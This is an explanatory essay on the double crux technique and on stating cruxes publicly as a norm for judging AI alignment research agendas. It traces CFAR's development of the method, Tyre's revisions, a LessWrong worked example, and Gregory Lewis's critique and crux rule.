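# Double crux and the public stating of cruxes as a norm for judging alignment research

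## Why alignment research is judged by argument, and where the word "crux" came from

A crux is a belief that you could not give up without changing your mind about some other claim or decision. It is stronger than a consideration, which is anything that makes a claim more or less likely, whether or not it could change your mind alone. Double crux is a conversation technique in which two people who disagree look for a belief that they also disagree about and that is a crux for both of them. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills at residential workshops, developed the technique in the mid-2010s. In AI alignment, the idea has since grown into a wider expectation that researchers say publicly which of their beliefs, if changed, would change what they work on.

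Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and keep doing it once they are more capable than the people who oversee them. A research agenda is a line of such work with its own problem, methods and reasons for expecting it to help. The agendas can look like different sciences. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the insides of trained neural networks to find out how they produce their outputs. Others test models from the outside for dangerous abilities. Still others study idealised reasoners mathematically and may never work with a trained model.

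### Why agendas are hard to compare

Alignment agendas ultimately aim at safe behaviour in AI more capable than today's, which nobody can observe yet. Many agendas produce measurements of how current models behave, but a training method that works on this year's models may stop working on later ones. A theorem about ideal agents may not describe anything that people build. Funders and colleagues still have to choose among agendas before anyone has results showing which ones succeed.

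*Finding Cruxes*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, shows how little feedback there can be on AI safety work. Its author works on the forum, at an organisation that also tries to help AI safety by recruiting researchers and hosting events. A colleague there had previously run a company selling Covid research to governments, where he could see every day what was going wrong, such as a late contractor or a lost client. The author had no comparable feedback, could not tell whether any of the organisation's projects helped, and had come to distrust the obvious substitutes. One was counting new safety researchers, but the author thinks that recruiting them has turned out to have "subtle problems" of its own.

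In that situation, people judge research by the arguments for it. An early case involves two organisations important to the history of crux-stating. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, was among the first groups to work on alignment. Its best-known agenda is agent foundations, mathematical research on ideal reasoning and agency. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) became one of the largest funders of AI safety work. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript of an October 2013 meeting between MIRI and Holden Karnofsky, who later led the funder. Karnofsky opened by saying that he, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt often told one another that MIRI's strategy was bad, but that he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why. He proposed that Luke Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI explain what they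 were working on and why, and that the others then respond.

Expert reviewers can check the technical work, but whether it will ever make an AI system safer remains a matter of argument. In 2016, outside reviewers read some of MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy. One of them wrote that it was hard to predict how far the methods in a formal logic project could go in practice, and classed the project as high-risk and high-reward. MIRI agreed, reported that the follow-up had been slow, and explained the project's purpose.

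### How far researchers disagree

Stated reasons are harder to weigh because researchers disagree about how AI will develop. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, found more division on strategy than an outsider might infer. The interviewer asked what the first human-level AI would look like, meaning a system that could do roughly all economically valuable cognitive work more cheaply than a person. Seven experts expected something close to the language models of the time, scaled up and with some changes, and four expected something quite different. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI takes control of the world, and two explicitly rejected it. The experts also had no consensus on the field's past mistakes. Their complaints included relying too much on theoretical argument, supporting the leading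 AI companies, advocating an unhelpful pause, and ignoring policy.

These counts are rough. Not every topic came up in every interview, so respondents who didn't express a view didn't necessarily disagree with it. The sample was not representative, and nobody from MIRI was available, although many respondents criticised MIRI. AI has also changed a lot since early 2024, and some respondents have probably changed their views. Still, sampling alone can't easily explain a spread this wide among people who mostly agree that AI poses an existential risk (a risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential).

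It matters which of a researcher's beliefs are cruxes. Two of the seven who expected human-level AI to come from language models added that the field should concentrate on that possibility however likely it was, because language models are the systems anyone can study now. Their forecast is apparently not a crux for their choice of research, so a critic who persuaded them that some other kind of AI would reach human level first would change their forecast but not their agenda.

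A handful of the respondents objected to the interview project itself. They thought people in AI safety already spend too much time thinking about theories of impact, which are accounts of how a piece of work would reduce risk.

### From a workshop exercise to a common word

Anna Salamon co-founded CFAR in 2011, and about 1,900 people have since attended one of its programmes lasting at least four and a half days. CFAR says it took some of the techniques it teaches from the academic literature, adapted others from outside practices, and developed others from scratch, including double crux.

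According to LessWrong's *Double Crux*, Duncan Sabien, then a CFAR instructor, wrote the first full public account of the technique, which appeared on CFAR's website and LessWrong between 2016 and early 2017. CFAR described double crux there as one of its newer concepts, settled at the core but still changing in execution, and named Julia Galef, Kenzi Amodei, Andrew Critch, Eli Tyre and Salamon among the people experimenting with it. CFAR also hoped it would help people think about complex and heavy topics such as existential risk. Tyre did much of the later development, and in *The Basic Double Crux pattern* he describes himself as the person affiliated with CFAR who has taught the technique most. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien credits Tyre as the main developer of a preparatory class called "Finding Cruxes" and says that double crux "has yet to receive formal study".

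LessWrong's reference entry *Crux*, by Bensinger, Raemon and gjm, defines a crux for a belief as a second belief where changing your mind about it would also change your mind "a lot" about the first. The idea is older than the name, and the entry links it to an essay titled "Is That Your True Rejection?", about noticing which of your objections to an argument would change your mind if answered.

*Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)*, an early post, observed that the technique had not spread beyond circles directly adjacent to CFAR and that people seemed to learn it mostly by word of mouth. Alignment research was one of those circles. In a post for CFAR at the end of 2025, Salamon writes that a large majority of the organisation's donations from 2012 to 2020 came from donors worried about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they otherwise expected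 it to help. In 2015 CFAR ran the MIRI Summer Fellows programme to test whether its training could get people to the point of doing direct work on an important problem. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* advertises four-day workshops at CFAR's house in Bodega Bay, which mixed material loosely similar to CFAR's with forecasting and the technical problems of AI risk. In the comments under *CFAR update and new CFAR workshops*, someone who helped run these workshops says they were explicitly recruitment programmes for MIRI.

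Someone who entered alignment work in those years therefore had a fair chance of meeting the word among people who had learned it at CFAR. This route is plausible but unproven, since "crux" is also ordinary English and researchers could have picked it up anywhere. The word is now clearly part of the field's standard vocabulary. The entry by Bensinger and colleagues also appears, with the same definition, on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for alignment research. The word seems to have spread further than the exercise, since many people write about their cruxes without ever having looked for a shared one with an opponent.

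CFAR has moved away from alignment. It stopped its regular workshops in 2020 and, apart from a series in the Czech Republic, was mostly inactive until September 2025, when it announced two pilot workshops. It also asked people to call it "A Center for Applied Rationality", to avoid looking like the one canonical place for the subject. Salamon writes that the new CFAR does not choose its activities to serve any goal about AI, including recruitment to AI safety. When CFAR advertised another workshop for autumn 2026, it said it wanted the event to feel like a small convention for "rationalist hobbyists". Sabien, a prominent critic of the revival, has publicly advised people not to attend. He objects to how some of the staff look after participants, not to double crux, and Salamon disputes his criticism.

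Double crux has survived these changes, though perhaps in a smaller role. In describing its new curriculum, CFAR lists double crux among the classic classes it kept, and says it dropped Internal Double Crux, a related technique that Salamon now considers often harmful. CFAR's *Sample Schedule*, which includes some of the new classes, has no class called Double Crux. It does have "Finding Cruxes", which teaches participants to ask what would change their mind about a belief, instead of listing the reasons for it as they usually would. The schedule may not show everything that happens at a workshop, but the emphasis has apparently shifted towards the part of the skill that a person can practise alone.

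### Private, paired and public

"Knowing your cruxes" can refer to three different practices, which people often confuse. Evidence that one of them works is not automatically evidence that the others do.

*Finding Cruxes* is mostly about looking for cruxes in private to make better decisions. If you expect a plan to take a month, you can ask whether you would still follow it if it took a year, six months, or three. The point where your answer changes shows roughly how much delay you would accept. Your reason doesn't have to sound good, because nobody else needs to accept it. The essay warns against starting with double crux, which requires several skills at once and tends to turn back into ordinary debate. *Keep your beliefs cruxy and your frames explicit* likewise treats noticing what would change your mind as the core skill, which you can develop on your own.

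Double crux needs two people. In LessWrong's example, one person thinks a lake is safe to swim in and believes it has no crocodiles, while the other thinks it is unsafe and believes it has some. Either would change their mind about swimming if persuaded about the crocodiles, so they can stop arguing about safety and go and find out whether there are any. Each can also ask the other questions and notice when a reason offered is not the one that matters. The process takes goodwill and time, sometimes hours and sometimes years. Two people arguing in front of readers are usually not doing double crux. In Salamon's post, John Salvatier, a current CFAR staff member, makes this point about a well-known debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson over how abruptly AI would take off. He thinks each man used the other as a foil to articulate his own position.

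A researcher can state cruxes publicly, without a partner, by writing down which beliefs, if changed, would change his or her agenda. Funders, rivals and possible recruits can all read them. The Unjournal, an organisation that looks for research questions worth evaluating, keeps a hand-curated record of posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum from April 2023 to April 2026 that contain explicit cruxes or statements of what would change the author's mind. The record includes each post's belief or condition and why it matters.

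CFAR's fundraising post gives a small example of publicly stated cruxes, though they concern an organisation's plans rather than a research agenda. Salamon writes that CFAR would probably continue even if nobody donated, and could sell its venue to fund a few more years. It would quit if, in addition, nobody wanted to engage with the project and everyone who tried the workshop wished they had their time back. Donations did fall short of the goal, and CFAR went on planning workshops, largely as the post had suggested it would. Because the cruxes were public, anyone can compare them with the decision.

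An audience can also make candour harder. Salamon recalls that in CFAR's earlier years, when someone publicly argued for a different course of action, she felt she had to change the plan, refute the critic, or arrange things so that critics would know less next time. A researcher whose salary depends on a funder's opinion of an agenda is under similar pressure, and may name a crux that sounds respectable or one that nobody is likely to overturn. The stated crux, the belief a person says would change their choice if it changed, can then differ from the actual crux, the belief whose change would in fact change that choice. The two can also differ when people are completely honest, if they are poor judges of what changes their minds.

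Even if a researcher is good at finding cruxes alone and at double crux with a willing colleague, the practice of stating cruxes publicly could still fail. The expectation that alignment researchers do this depends on the further claim that it helps them, and the people who fund or join them, make better choices about research. It may instead mainly reward those who argue well.

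## How double crux works

Sabien's exposition for CFAR starts from a claim, A, that one person believes and another rejects. They look for a second claim, B, that they also disagree about. B qualifies if the person who believes A would drop it on learning that B is false, and the person who rejects A would accept it on learning that B is true. In his example, A is the claim that middle school students should wear uniforms. B might be that uniforms soften class distinctions, because rich and poor students can no longer judge one another by their clothes. The supporter believes this and the opponent thinks it naive.

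Ideally B is more concrete and easier to investigate than A. If the pair still can't check B, they can treat it as their new disagreement and look for a C underneath it, then a D, until they reach something they can look up or test.

### Why finding B counts as progress

Sabien counts finding B as a victory, even though nobody has yet established what uniforms do to class distinctions, because the pair now agree that schools should have uniforms if B is true and shouldn't if B is false. Since both have said in advance what they would do with the answer, they can look for it together. In his later handbook chapter, Sabien makes the official goal for both people to accept the same if-then statements, whether or not they have settled the original argument.

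The two sides may agree on less than this suggests. Strictly, the supporter has only promised to drop A if B is false, and the opponent has only promised to adopt A if B is true. The supporter may also need uniforms to be affordable, which the opponent may take for granted. This difference does no harm as long as both would agree about A once they knew whether B was true.

The promises are also predictions about the pair's own minds, and they can be wrong. Sabien accepts that two people may settle B and then find that one of them hasn't moved on A. He still calls this progress, because they refused to stop at "agree to disagree" and understand each other better. That standard is generous, since a school board that had to vote would have learned something about uniforms but would still be split.

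### The five steps, with an example from alignment

CFAR's published procedure has five steps: find a disagreement, operationalise it, seek double cruxes, check them, and repeat. Sabien warned that CFAR had designed the list to accompany an hour-long lecture and several exercises, so it has gaps when read alone. An invented example can help fill them. Ruth and Daniel work on the same small research team and disagree about how it should spend next year. Ruth wants to study models' internals through interpretability, and Daniel wants to test their behaviour from the outside.

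They have already found their disagreement. A difference in confidence would also have been enough, such as one person being 60% sure of a claim and the other 90%. The method suits their case unusually well because they share a budget and can't each go their own way. In *New post*, a long list of his opinions about the technique, Tyre describes the ideal use as one where two people must make a real decision together and both have strong gut feelings about it.

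To operationalise a disagreement is to restate it so that an observation or a specific decision could settle it. Sabien suggests defining terms, choosing particular test cases, and arguing about actions where possible. Ruth and Daniel can't check whether "interpretability is more promising", but "our team should spend next year on interpretability instead of behavioural testing" is at least a decision. They then define a hidden objective as a goal that a model pursues without revealing it in what it says or does under test. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in settling the definition they discover that Ruth has been counting the study of that text as interpretability, while Daniel has been counting it as testing. They decide to count it as testing, because the text is part of the model's output.

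If that had been their whole disagreement, they could have stopped there, and Sabien would have called it a success. His handbook chapter describes analysts under Sherman Kent, a CIA officer in the 1950s, who all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report but meant anything from 20% to 80% by it. Tyre thinks that about half of disagreements disappear once people make them specific, and that being specific provides about 60% of double crux's power. These figures are an experienced teacher's impressions, not measurements. If they are roughly right, much of the benefit comes before anyone looks for a crux.

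Ruth and Daniel next look for cruxes separately, so that neither anchors on the other's list. *Retrospective on teaching rationality workshops*, by an organiser who adapted CFAR's classes for an effective altruism group in Cambridge, has instructions for this. You list your arguments for the conclusion, then imagine that each one is false and check whether you would still hold the conclusion. Daniel writes that AI companies act on behavioural results, that tests work on models whose internals the team can't inspect, and that interpretability won't soon find anything dangerous that good tests would miss. He would still want to run the tests if companies ignored the results, and also if the team could inspect every model, so his first two points are considerations. But if interpretability were about to expose dangerous goals that no test could, he would want the team working on it, so his third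 point is a crux. Ruth's list includes her colleagues' experience with interpretability, which isn't a crux for her, and her expectation that the field will soon catch what tests miss, which is.

Ruth and Daniel compare lists, and each says what would change their mind. After some discussion of what "soon" and "dangerous" mean, they write down one sentence: "within two years interpretability will reveal hidden objectives that behavioural tests miss". Ruth believes this and Daniel doubts it, and each would give up their own plan if they changed their mind about it.

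Sabien calls the next step "resonate". Each person spends some time imagining that the crux is true and then that it is false, and watches for hesitations about the if-then statement. Daniel pictures himself two years on, reading that researchers have found a hidden objective in a model that had passed every test. He asks himself whether he would wish his own team had spent the year on interpretability. He hesitates, because a larger group might have made the discovery without them, but on reflection he would still want his team to have learned how to use such methods. Ruth pictures two years with no such discovery. If she finds that she would still expect the work to produce useful results in year five, the sentence is not a crux for her and they have to go back to their lists. If she would instead think the year better spent on tests that already work, it remains a crux for her.

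They can't wait two years to decide about next year, so they repeat the process with the crux as the new dispute and look for what would change their minds about it now. They might ask a colleague to train hidden objectives into several models, then let one group examine the models' internals while another can only run tests, and see whether the first group finds objectives that the second misses. The result wouldn't settle the matter, since a planted objective may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, but both would want to see it. The five steps don't determine how far the result should move either of them, which is a question about probabilities.

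### What the method asks of people

Sabien lists four prerequisites for double crux. The first is being able to think that you might be the one who is wrong. The second is good faith, which means assuming that other people have reasons for their beliefs and that you would believe roughly the same things if you had had their experiences. The third is confidence that a well-defined question has a true answer, even if nobody can find it in practice. The fourth is curiosity about the truth, or at least about how the other person sees things.

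He defends good faith with a bag of marbles, 70% of them black. If you must guess the colour of each marble you draw, you do best by guessing black every time, although you know that some will be white. Likewise, he argues, you will misjudge the fewest people if you assume each one means well until you have clear and specific evidence otherwise. The argument depends on most people being sincere, which he asserts, and on all mistakes being equally bad. Wrongly trusting a colleague may waste an afternoon, but wrongly trusting someone who wants your grant money could do much more harm. Tyre is less strict about the prerequisites. He finds that good faith and an interest in the truth make double crux much easier, but that people can have a productive conversation even when defensive or emotional, if someone has the additional skills to handle it.

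Ruth and Daniel both know the method and have agreed to use it, which Sabien calls the strong version. In the weak version, only one person knows it and tries to improve the conversation alone, which is harder. If Daniel were already angry and had never heard of double crux, a proposal to discuss the underlying reasons for his beliefs might sound like a request to show Ruth where to attack. Sabien advises someone in Ruth's position to approach the conversation with the question "What do you see that I don't?" She should be the first to explain her reasons and what would prove them wrong, and she shouldn't act as the authority on what Daniel thinks. Sabien adds that people can tell when someone is only pretending.

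Even two willing people can drift back into vague language, so both Sabien and Tyre want the current claim written down where everyone can see it. They can also name the wrong belief. The Cambridge organiser warns that it is easy to decide that something *should* be a crux when it isn't your real reason and you just can't imagine it being false. And they can try too hard to find a single crux when each person's view rests on several beliefs, which critics think is the normal situation. If each person has something like eight supporting beliefs, any five of which would be enough, Sabien tells them to say so and carry on in whatever way seems best.

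A reader's comment under the handbook chapter describes a different failure. The commenter had practised double crux with several rationalists on a question like whether a surgeon was cutting a patient correctly, when none of them knew any medicine. They searched their existing beliefs for a testable crux when they should have opened a textbook. The published steps make this mistake easy, since most of them direct attention to what the participants already believe. Ruth and Daniel would make the same mistake if they spent an afternoon on their intuitions about hidden objectives without reading what other teams had found.

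Double crux is also harder in front of an audience. In the comments under *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, Tyre points out that people resist admitting in public that one claim is a crux for another, because a casual observer may take the admission as an endorsement. Daniel can tell Ruth privately that he would switch to interpretability if it could find what tests miss. If he wrote the same thing on a public forum, some readers might remember only that he had doubts about testing.

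### What CFAR and Tyre changed

CFAR's *Participant Handbook* (Sabien, 2021) rates double crux "Preliminary/tentative", the lowest of the five levels of confidence CFAR gave its classes. It keeps the five steps in the same order but defines a crux more loosely. In the original exposition, learning that B was false had to be "sufficient" to make you give up A. In the handbook, B needs only "the potential to influence either of you" to change your mind about A. Taken literally, that would admit many ordinary considerations. Sabien still uses the word "crux" in the same passage and probably didn't mean to redefine it, but anyone who learned the idea from the later wording could reasonably list as cruxes beliefs whose falsity alone would never overturn their conclusion.

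The more deliberate change was to teach people to examine their own beliefs first. Sabien had admitted in the exposition that finding cruxes was the weakest part of CFAR's teaching and involved "some form of magic" that the instructors hadn't pinned down. Tyre's preparatory class, "Finding Cruxes", seems aimed at that gap. Sabien says it gave models and concrete suggestions for examining the structure of one's beliefs, and notes that nobody had written it up. According to a comment under his chapter, CFAR also increasingly emphasized "the spirit of double crux", in which participants would work on their own cruxes, look for more concrete claims and hide less of their reasoning, without necessarily following the formal procedure.

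Tyre himself no longer endorses the five steps as a way to steer a conversation. In his experience, shared cruxes seldom come from two people comparing lists they made alone. More often one person makes a point, and the other checks whether it would be a crux for them too. His replacement has four moves, which he usually teaches with a facilitator asking the questions:

1. Restate the first person's point until they agree that you have understood it.
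2. Ask whether they would change their mind if the point turned out to be false.
3. Ask whether the second person believes the point.
4. Ask whether the second person would change their mind if it turned out to be true.

A facilitator would probably start with Ruth, since Tyre suggests beginning with whoever is making the more positive claim. She says interpretability will soon catch hidden objectives that tests miss, and that she would drop her plan if it couldn't. Daniel says he doesn't believe this but would switch if he did, so they have reached the same crux without making any lists.

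Real conversations are slower. Each move can take fifteen minutes, because people tend to talk around a point for many paragraphs before they find a sentence that captures it. Tyre prefers to set aside at least four hours, and says that most of that time goes on defensiveness and on translating between the two people's ways of thinking. He also doubts that most participants learn the skill from CFAR's roughly hour-long class, and thinks that one person can't easily carry out the four moves without the other's cooperation.

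The four moves can also produce a crux that doesn't help. After a practice session with Tyre, a participant named Mark described a disagreement about whether advertising does more harm than good. The pair's double crux was how bad the negative parts of advertising are. Either person would have changed sides if persuaded about that, but it was almost the same as the original question. Mark called it a "sideways" crux, as opposed to a deeper one.

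### A published attempt

In 2017 LessWrong readers complained that they had no clear, public, real example of double crux to learn from. A user called SilentCal set up the *Productive Disagreement Practice Thread*, where one person would post a disputed opinion and another would respond, at first without arguing. Raemon posted the opinion that the site's front page should prominently display *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan-fiction novel by Yudkowsky that had brought many people to the forum. gjm disagreed, and that October Raemon published their exchange as *Double Crux Example*.

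gjm began with the case against. Regular users already knew about the novel, so it would only take up space. Among newcomers, he expected it to drive away more interesting people than it attracted. He then listed what would change his mind, including evidence that his guess about the numbers was wrong. Raemon replied that the site's value came mostly from a small number of ambitious, careful thinkers, and that the novel could inspire such people. It had changed the course of his own life after several other books had failed to. He would change his mind if it put off too many people of this kind compared with the number it made more ambitious.

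They quickly agreed that neither the novel nor the site's other old material should take up much of the front page for established users, which left the question of what newcomers should see. gjm then divided the affected newcomers into five groups, from those the novel would inspire to those who would laugh at it and speak badly of the site elsewhere. He wrote that whether the benefits across these groups outweighed the harms was probably a double crux, but he wasn't sure how useful it was. He worried that they had found a "Fully General Answer" to every question about what is best, which is to see which option has better consequences overall.

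His worry was justified. Nearly any two people who care about consequences could adopt that crux on nearly any subject and still disagree as much as before. Ruth and Daniel's sentence about hidden objectives rules out much more. The exchange improved when Raemon proposed putting questions about the novel's effects in a LessWrong survey. gjm suggested that Raemon might change his mind if nobody else reported that the book had changed their life, and that gjm might change his own if 10% of readers did. Those conditions are close to what double crux is supposed to produce, although both participants hedged. A survey of LessWrong users would miss most of the people who had seen the novel and left. Raemon thought a proper answer would need a randomised trial that included outsiders, which he considered impractical, and he was in no hurry to pursue even the survey.

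A reader named Said then wrote that he had read the whole exchange and couldn't find a resolution in it. Raemon had said yes before the exercise and gjm had said no, and Said asked what each of them said afterwards. Raemon answered that the last two rounds were "basically nothing but resolution". In his view, questions that people disagree about this seriously are almost always badly posed, and double crux is meant to replace them with another question that both sides agree would answer the first. He did add a seven-point summary, though it doesn't directly answer Said's question, and suggested that pairs should normally finish with a joint statement. gjm later said that he had no objection to the summary.

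gjm wrote that Raemon's argument about inspiration had moved him slightly, but nowhere near enough to change his no. Raemon had come to think that the existing display wasn't worth how strange it made the site look, and was open to a less conspicuous link to "rational fiction" in general. He credited gjm with persuading him of this in a different thread. The exercise succeeded by Sabien's standard, since the two agreed on which question mattered and on a first step towards answering it. Said was applying the ordinary standard, by which a disagreement is resolved when somebody changes their mind or both people can say why they haven't.

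There was still some evidence on the crux. One commenter wrote that the novel was responsible for most of their current life choices, including a move from Germany to the San Francisco Bay Area. About a month later, *Revisiting HPMOR* reported that its author had joined LessWrong because of the novel but had found the novel elsewhere, and guessed that few of the people it might attract would discover it through the site. The first account supports Raemon's belief that the book can change lives, and the second supports gjm's doubt that the front page contributes much to this. Neither account is evidence about the people the novel had driven away, because they were not there to comment.

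## When a belief really is a crux

People who disagree about a hard question may not share a crux, and Gregory Lewis (2017) argued in *Contra double crux* that they usually don't. Lewis, who had worked in public health and wrote on LessWrong as Thrasymachus, thought this might explain why so many readers had trouble making the technique work. Sabien, Tyre and others from CFAR replied in the comments, and their exchange with Lewis covers what a crux is in more depth than CFAR's teaching materials do.

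### Beliefs that rest on many considerations

Lewis has opinions on whether MIRI does good work, whether God exists and whether Britain should raise its top rate of income tax. He reached each by weighing many considerations on both sides. For instance, he is sceptical about God and takes seriously the argument from evil, which holds that a good and all-powerful God would not allow so much suffering. He expects he would stay fairly sceptical even if someone persuaded him that this argument fails. A believer who came to accept the argument might also keep believing for other reasons. The two could therefore settle their disagreement about the argument without either changing their mind about God.

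Your confidence in a claim can rest entirely on a set of arguments, none of which is a crux. Suppose you start at even odds and then meet eight independent arguments for the claim, each of which multiplies the odds by 1.5. You end at about 26 to 1, a credence of 96%. If someone then fully refutes one of the arguments, you drop to 17 to 1, or 94%. Refuting five of the eight would still leave you at 77%.

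Lewis thinks this is the normal situation on questions where reasonable people differ. Many separate lines of evidence support evolution, and philosophers of religion have many arguments, each with its own objections and replies. If cruxes are rare for one person, shared cruxes must be rarer still, and Lewis suggests they are "(roughly) exponentially" rarer. His suggestion assumes that two people's cruxes are more or less independent. Sabien replied that people from the same culture often hold matching or opposite opinions on the same points, so their cruxes overlap more than chance would predict. Sabien is probably right about two alignment researchers who have read the same papers.

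The same belief can be a crux for one person and only a consideration for the other. Lewis had a bet with Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about AI risk, on whether MIRI was doing good research. Lewis expected that losing would change his view of MIRI's work from unfavourable to favourable. He saw no reason why losing should change Shulman's view the other way, since Shulman's good opinion might rest on evidence unrelated to the bet. In that case, the bet could end their disagreement only if Shulman won.

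Lewis also doubts that changing sides is what matters. Going from 49% to 51% confidence counts as changing your mind and going from 51% to 99% doesn't, though the larger move will usually affect what you do far more. He thinks he differs more from a convinced atheist than from a doubter who leans slightly towards belief. Sabien's exposition lets people double crux over a difference in confidence, but Lewis thinks phrases like "somewhat confident" and "almost certain" are too vague for two people to agree on when somebody has moved from one to the other. If any change in confidence counts as changing your mind, then "crux" means no more than "consideration".

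In the comments, Lewis went further and argued that finding a crux should worry you. If specialists base their views on many considerations, and yours depends on one that a single conversation could overturn, you have probably given that one too much weight. Two people who find a shared crux and settle it may then both become more confident and less accurate. Lewis would have them first check whether specialists agree that the question depends on that point. In his experience, good reasoners usually disagree about how much a piece of evidence should count, and seldom about whether it is relevant or which way it points.

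Sabien partly agreed. He expected careful LessWrong readers to find fewer cruxes than the average CFAR participant, because they try not to let a belief rest on a single reason. Another commenter had seen double crux help people who presented a view as a single block, because they began to describe a web of reasons once they started the exercise. Both sides were reporting impressions. Lewis's advice also works better for some subjects than others. Someone unsure about tax policy can ask which considerations most economists think would settle the question, but in a dispute between two alignment agendas the specialists are often the people who disagree.

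### How good philosophers argue

Lewis bases his alternative on discussions he has watched and joined among some very able philosophers he knows. When they notice that their credences in some belief are far apart, each offers the considerations that most raise or lower their own credence. They then decide which to discuss first. A consideration goes near the top of the list if they disagree about it a lot, if changing their minds about it would shift their credence in the main belief, and if someone might be persuaded. They work down the list, moving on when the next item looks more productive than the current one.

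This way of arguing doesn't require a consideration to be decisive, or to matter equally to both people. For example, an atheist can attack the theist's answer to the argument from evil while the theist attacks the atheist's view of morality. The philosophers also avoid arguing about beliefs that nobody is going to give up. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, and a deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, may know that their moral theories are a double crux for their dispute about euthanasia. But they also know that neither will convert the other in one conversation, so they talk about something else. When one of them doesn't know an important argument, they often stop so that he can go and read about it. Lewis guesses that reading a book is surprisingly often better than talking to an opponent.

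Ruth and Daniel's conversation would have gone differently under Lewis's method. Daniel set aside his point that AI companies act on behavioural results, because he would want to run the tests even if companies didn't act on the results. With Lewis's method, that point would have gone on the list, and if Ruth had never thought about it, it might have shifted her view faster than any discussion of hidden objectives.

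Sabien claimed that these steps overlap with double crux by about 85%, while Lewis put it at 25%. Their estimates differed because Sabien included all the habits that CFAR teaches alongside the technique, and Lewis meant only the search for a shared C underneath B. Lewis suspected that double crux gets credit for the effects of goodwill and open-mindedness, which would improve any discussion. Sabien answered that telling people to have these virtues doesn't work very well, but telling them to look for cruxes somehow makes them practise the virtues. He also thought it unfair to compare a class of a few hours with what professional philosophers do after years of training, and guessed that the class could bring people to about a quarter of the philosophers' skill.

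Tyre sometimes works in a way that Lewis would recognise. In *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, he describes listing all the key considerations, checking that the list is relevant and complete, and then dealing with them one at a time, often by breaking each into sub-considerations. He says this absolutely requires paper and a firm, gentle facilitator, because almost everyone tries to jump between points unless they can see their other concerns written down.

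Lewis partly admits a weakness in his case for his philosophers. It rests on his private observation of people he admires, yet he rejects much the same kind of evidence from CFAR. He does show that his method avoids the theoretical problems he raises, since it works just as well when nobody has a crux.

### On the moon

Tyre's best reply is that having many reasons for a belief doesn't rule out having a crux. He has many reasons to think that objects accelerate under gravity at about 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks, experiments he did at school and his general trust in science. If he found out that he was on the moon, all of them would become irrelevant at once. He could still trust the textbooks, but all his reasons support his conclusion only on the assumption that he is on Earth.

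Tyre thinks that in many stubborn disagreements, two people accept the same evidence but differ over which evidence matters. In one lightly fictionalised example, you give someone a great deal of evidence about the damage that climate change will do. They agree with all of it but still don't care about cutting emissions, because they assume things are already so bad that only geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) can help. Tyre also reports a complete double crux from a real conversation about open borders. One person astonished the other by believing that open borders would hardly change the number of people moving to the United States. They settled that point with published statistics and a rough estimate.

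The eight-argument calculation assumed independent arguments, but the moon case shows that the reasons for a belief can also depend on a shared assumption, as Tyre's reasons for believing the 9.8 figure do. The case doesn't show how often people disagree about such an assumption, and nearly everyone who argues about gravity agrees about which planet they are on. Tyre's claim is more modest than the example suggests, since he thinks shared cruxes are most common in joint decisions like Ruth and Daniel's.

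A different commenter suggested combining many small reasons into one higher-level claim and treating that as the crux. Lewis might say he would believe in God if the argument from evil became this much weaker and the argument from design this much stronger. Lewis objected that a slightly smaller change in one and a slightly larger change in the other would also be enough, as would countless combinations involving other arguments, so the pair would have nothing in particular to discuss. Tyre's later post *A taxonomy of Cruxes* allows for such cases. It distinguishes "unitary" cruxes, the single propositions of the standard account, from "conjunctive" and "disjunctive" ones. This describes how people hold beliefs more accurately, but loses some of the simplicity that made the technique attractive.

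The same commenter pointed out that your opponent may have a decisive argument you have never heard. In a sense, everyone has an implicit crux for most of their beliefs, which is that no overwhelming argument exists against the belief. Lewis thought such arguments should be rare on well-studied questions. Plenty of economists know the Laffer curve, which says that beyond some point a higher tax rate brings in less revenue, and still favour higher top rates. An amateur who thinks the curve settles the matter has probably overrated it. If specialists regard an argument as decisive, you can look it up and needn't debate it. This reasoning is persuasive for economics but weaker for alignment agendas, where a critic may well have noticed something that few others have examined.

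How often cruxes turn up is partly an empirical question, and CFAR's own people answered it differently. Sabien said that there is "surprisingly often one crux" behind a belief, while his colleague Dan wrote that a typical belief has many. Sabien said he would value the technique highly if people could find double cruxes in 40–70% of disagreements, and would lean towards giving up on it if they could do so in only 10–25%. Lewis distrusted CFAR's evidence on this, most of which came from its staff and paying participants.

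### The crux rule, and where it fails

Lewis also turned the definition of a crux into a test. From here on, B is the belief in dispute and C is its possible crux, so B now stands where A stood in Sabien's exposition. Lewis reads "C is a crux for B" as "if C is false, then B is false". It follows that whenever B is true, C must be true as well. Every possibility in which B holds is also one in which C holds, and there may be others in which only C does, so

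P(C) ≥ P(B).

The crux rule is that you should not be more confident of a belief than of any crux for it. Lewis imagines someone who is 90% sure that raising taxes would be bad. Their crux is that it would cause a recession, but they are only 60% sure of that. By their own account, there is a 40% chance of no recession, in which case raising taxes wouldn't be bad, so they can't be more than 60% sure that it would be. Having several cruxes lowers the limit. Someone with three independent cruxes, each at 80%, can be at most 51% confident of the belief that depends on them.

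Considerations impose no such limit, because several uncertain arguments can together support a conclusion more certain than any of them. Lewis therefore proposed asking people who know how to look for cruxes to write down their credences in some beliefs and in the cruxes they had found for those beliefs. He offered five-to-one odds that more than a quarter of the cases would break the rule, which he would take as a sign that people were calling strong considerations cruxes. When Lewis first suggested the test, Dan answered that he wasn't sure he disagreed with the prediction.

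The derivation is valid, but it starts from a stricter definition than the one CFAR teaches. To change your mind about B you only have to go from thinking it more likely than not to thinking it less likely than not. You don't have to become certain that it is false. The general formula for a credence in B is

P(B) = P(C) × P(B given C) + P(not-C) × P(B given not-C),

and the crux rule holds for certain only if the last term is zero.

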